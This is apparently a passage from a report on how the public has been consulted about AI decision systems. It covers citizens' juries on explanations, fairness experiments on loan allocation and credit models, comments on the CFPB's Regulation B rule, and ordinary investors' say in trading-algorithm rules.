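The juries did not discuss credit, but the same reasoning suggests that people would value explanations from lenders. With an explanation, a refused borrower can correct a mistake or improve their finances and apply again, much like a rejected job applicant. People might feel differently if getting explanations meant using a less accurate model that raised interest rates for everyone.

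The choice of witnesses may partly explain the contrast between medicine and the other uses. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, but the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were professionals, not job applicants or defendants. Hearing from someone a system had wrongly rejected might have changed some votes.

The juries also disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's votes split equally between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose system B. Both juries had the same materials, presentations and facilitators, so the difference probably came from who the jurors were and how their discussions went. An authority that held only one jury could easily have mistaken a local result for the public's view.

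Asking people to make a trade-off is still more informative than asking whether they like explanations. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the physicians were not asked how much accuracy they would give up for it. The juries' three options were also flawed, because better explanations always came with lower accuracy. In practice, a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one, so no trade-off is needed.

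The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, helped fund the juries and used their findings in guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. The guidance advises organisations to consider the context when they explain AI decisions. Hubbard (2019) wrote in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters* that the guidance would also inform how the ICO assesses AI systems.

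### Which kind of fairness do people want from lenders?

Experiments on fairness have produced conflicting answers, largely because they offered people different choices.

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked 200 Americans online to rate the fairness of three ways a loan officer could allocate $50,000 between two applicants: giving everything to the applicant with the better repayment rate, splitting the money equally, or dividing it in proportion to the two rates. With repayment rates of 70% and 40%, for example, the proportional split would be about $31,800 and $18,200. Participants consistently rated the proportional split fairer than an equal split. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the better rate, except when the gap in repayment rates was very large.

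In a second experiment, 1,800 people also learned that one applicant was Black and the other white. The proportional split remained the most popular overall. When the gap in repayment rates was large, participants thought it fairer to give all the money to the applicant with the higher rate than to split it equally, but only if that applicant was Black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support for affirmative action. Under the definitions they were testing, race should make no difference once the repayment rates are known.

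These results are hard to apply to a credit model. A lender usually approves or refuses each application rather than dividing a fixed sum between two people. The proportional split would also lend $18,200 to someone with a 40% repayment rate, which could harm the borrower as well as the lender.

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, compared definitions of fairness closer to the ones an auditor might use, but they asked about predicting crime and skin cancer, not lending. They recruited 100 people for each topic and showed each person up to 20 pairs of algorithms, with each algorithm's predictions for ten people and the true outcomes. For each pair, they asked which algorithm was more discriminatory.

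In the crime experiment, 80% of participants made choices that best fit a rule of equal prediction rates across groups, as did 73% in the cancer experiment. In lending, that rule would mean equal approval rates. The researchers had expected people to care more about errors.

One possible reason is that equal prediction rates are the easiest to check. A participant can count the predictions for each group and ignore what happened afterwards. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) points out that even college-educated people often can't calculate group percentages in their heads, and that how a chart displays the data can affect their judgement. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by doing the calculations for another 20 people per topic. Equal prediction rates still fitted 17 of the 20 in the crime experiment, but only 9 in the cancer experiment.

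Newer studies of credit gave people more help and more options. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, explained eight definitions of fairness to 18 people without AI expertise and asked for their favourites. Nobody's first choice was equal approval rates regardless of finances. The most popular choice, with seven supporters, was equal approval rates among applicants with similar finances. One participant pointed out that age can affect credit history, so comparing only people with similar histories could hide a disadvantage for the young.

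The same team later let people decide which characteristics to check, how to measure fairness for each, and how large a gap to allow. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 26 people. Again, nobody chose equal approval rates. The most common choice was to change one fact about an applicant, such as their age, and check that the model's decision stayed the same.

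| Study | Options | Most popular choice |
|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | Three ways to allocate a loan | Divide it in proportion to repayment rates |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Four comparisons between groups, for crime and cancer | Equal prediction rates |
| Luo and colleagues, 18 people | Eight definitions, for groups and individuals | Equal approval rates among similar applicants |
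| Luo and colleagues, 26 people | Eight definitions, or one of their own | Same decision if one fact changes |

Equality between groups was not an option in the first study, and it was the only kind of fairness people could ask for in the second. In the two newer studies, participants could choose to compare groups or individuals, and many preferred to compare individuals. But in the later of these two, the researchers also described each definition's strengths and weaknesses, which may have steered people away from equal approval rates. None of these results is good evidence of what the public as a whole wants from lenders.

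The later study is more useful as a source of questions that experts might miss. Fifteen of the 26 participants wanted to check whether the model penalised people based on whether they had given a telephone number. No discrimination law protects people without a phone number, but an auditor could easily test for this. Twenty participants chose different definitions for different characteristics, so asking them for a single favourite would have missed part of their view.

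Participants set strict limits. For several common choices, the average acceptable gap was between 3% and 6%, whereas the traditional American warning sign is an approval rate 20% below the comparison group's. But the question about limits did not mention what a stricter limit might cost borrowers or lenders. Checking a strict limit also takes a lot of data. If a lender's true approval rate were 70% for each group, a sample of 100 people from each would show a gap of more than 5 percentage points about 40% of the time. Experts would therefore have to tell the public how often a fair model would fail by chance.

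The study had 30 participants, but the researchers left four out of the analysis because those four thought fairness meant judging applicants on their ability to repay. This kept the analysis consistent but also removed a view that many lenders share. A public panel would have to include people with this view and let them argue with the others.

In the 2024 study, three teams did negotiate, and each had to agree unanimously on a definition. The first team reached agreement mainly by majority voting, with the minority giving up its preferences. Wong's objection to deciding by votes alone applies here too.

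### 64,500 comments on a credit rule

Far more people gave their views on American credit law, but the process involved no deliberation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal to remove the effects test from Regulation B, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Most opposed the rule. Opponents included consumer advocates, state attorneys general and members of Congress, while industry commenters supported it. The final rule was "largely unchanged" from the proposal, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley.

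The same rule also narrowed a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special lending programmes that take account of race or sex. Some opponents may have cared mainly about those changes, so the total does not measure opinion on the effects test alone.

People who comment on a rule don't have to read the other side's evidence or answer its arguments. Workshops and juries give everyone the same information to discuss, and can include people who would never write to a regulator.

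The advantage of comments over workshops and juries is that an American agency must consider significant objections and explain its decision, and a court can overturn a rule if the agency doesn't. The British transport department had no such duty to its 84 participants. But an American agency doesn't have to follow the majority of commenters. The bureau treated the question as one of interpreting the statute, so comments could influence it only by showing that it had misread the law.

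People who want a different policy would therefore do better to persuade Congress, which can change the statute. A citizens' jury could help legislators decide what to put in it, for example by discussing whether lenders should have to justify unintended gaps between groups.

### Have ordinary investors had a say?

Ordinary investors can comment on proposed trading rules. Many did after the SEC proposed changes in December 2022 to how brokers handle small investors' orders. The agency withdrew those proposals in June 2025. Investors also have representatives on the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, and ESMA must consult a stakeholder group that includes both consumers and financial firms.

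But a representative can't always say how ordinary investors would weigh one harm against another, and technical consultations are likely to attract mostly firms. Few savers would have an opinion on how many messages a trading system should handle in a stress test, but trading firms and exchanges would, because they understand the question and would pay for the equipment.

Ordinary investors still have a stake in the answer. Suppose someone owns 100 shares worth $50 each and has told a broker to sell if the price falls to $45. In a flash crash, the price might drop so quickly that the shares sell for $30, and then return to $50 a few minutes later. The investor would be $2,000 worse off than if they had left no instruction.

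A regulator could ask a panel of investors about that risk without asking them to design a control. Suppose that each year, tighter limits on trading algorithms would cost ten million investors $3 each and save 10,000 of them from losing $2,000 each. The limits would cost $30 million and save $20 million, so an economist who compared only the totals would reject them. But many investors might gladly pay $3 a year to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2,000.
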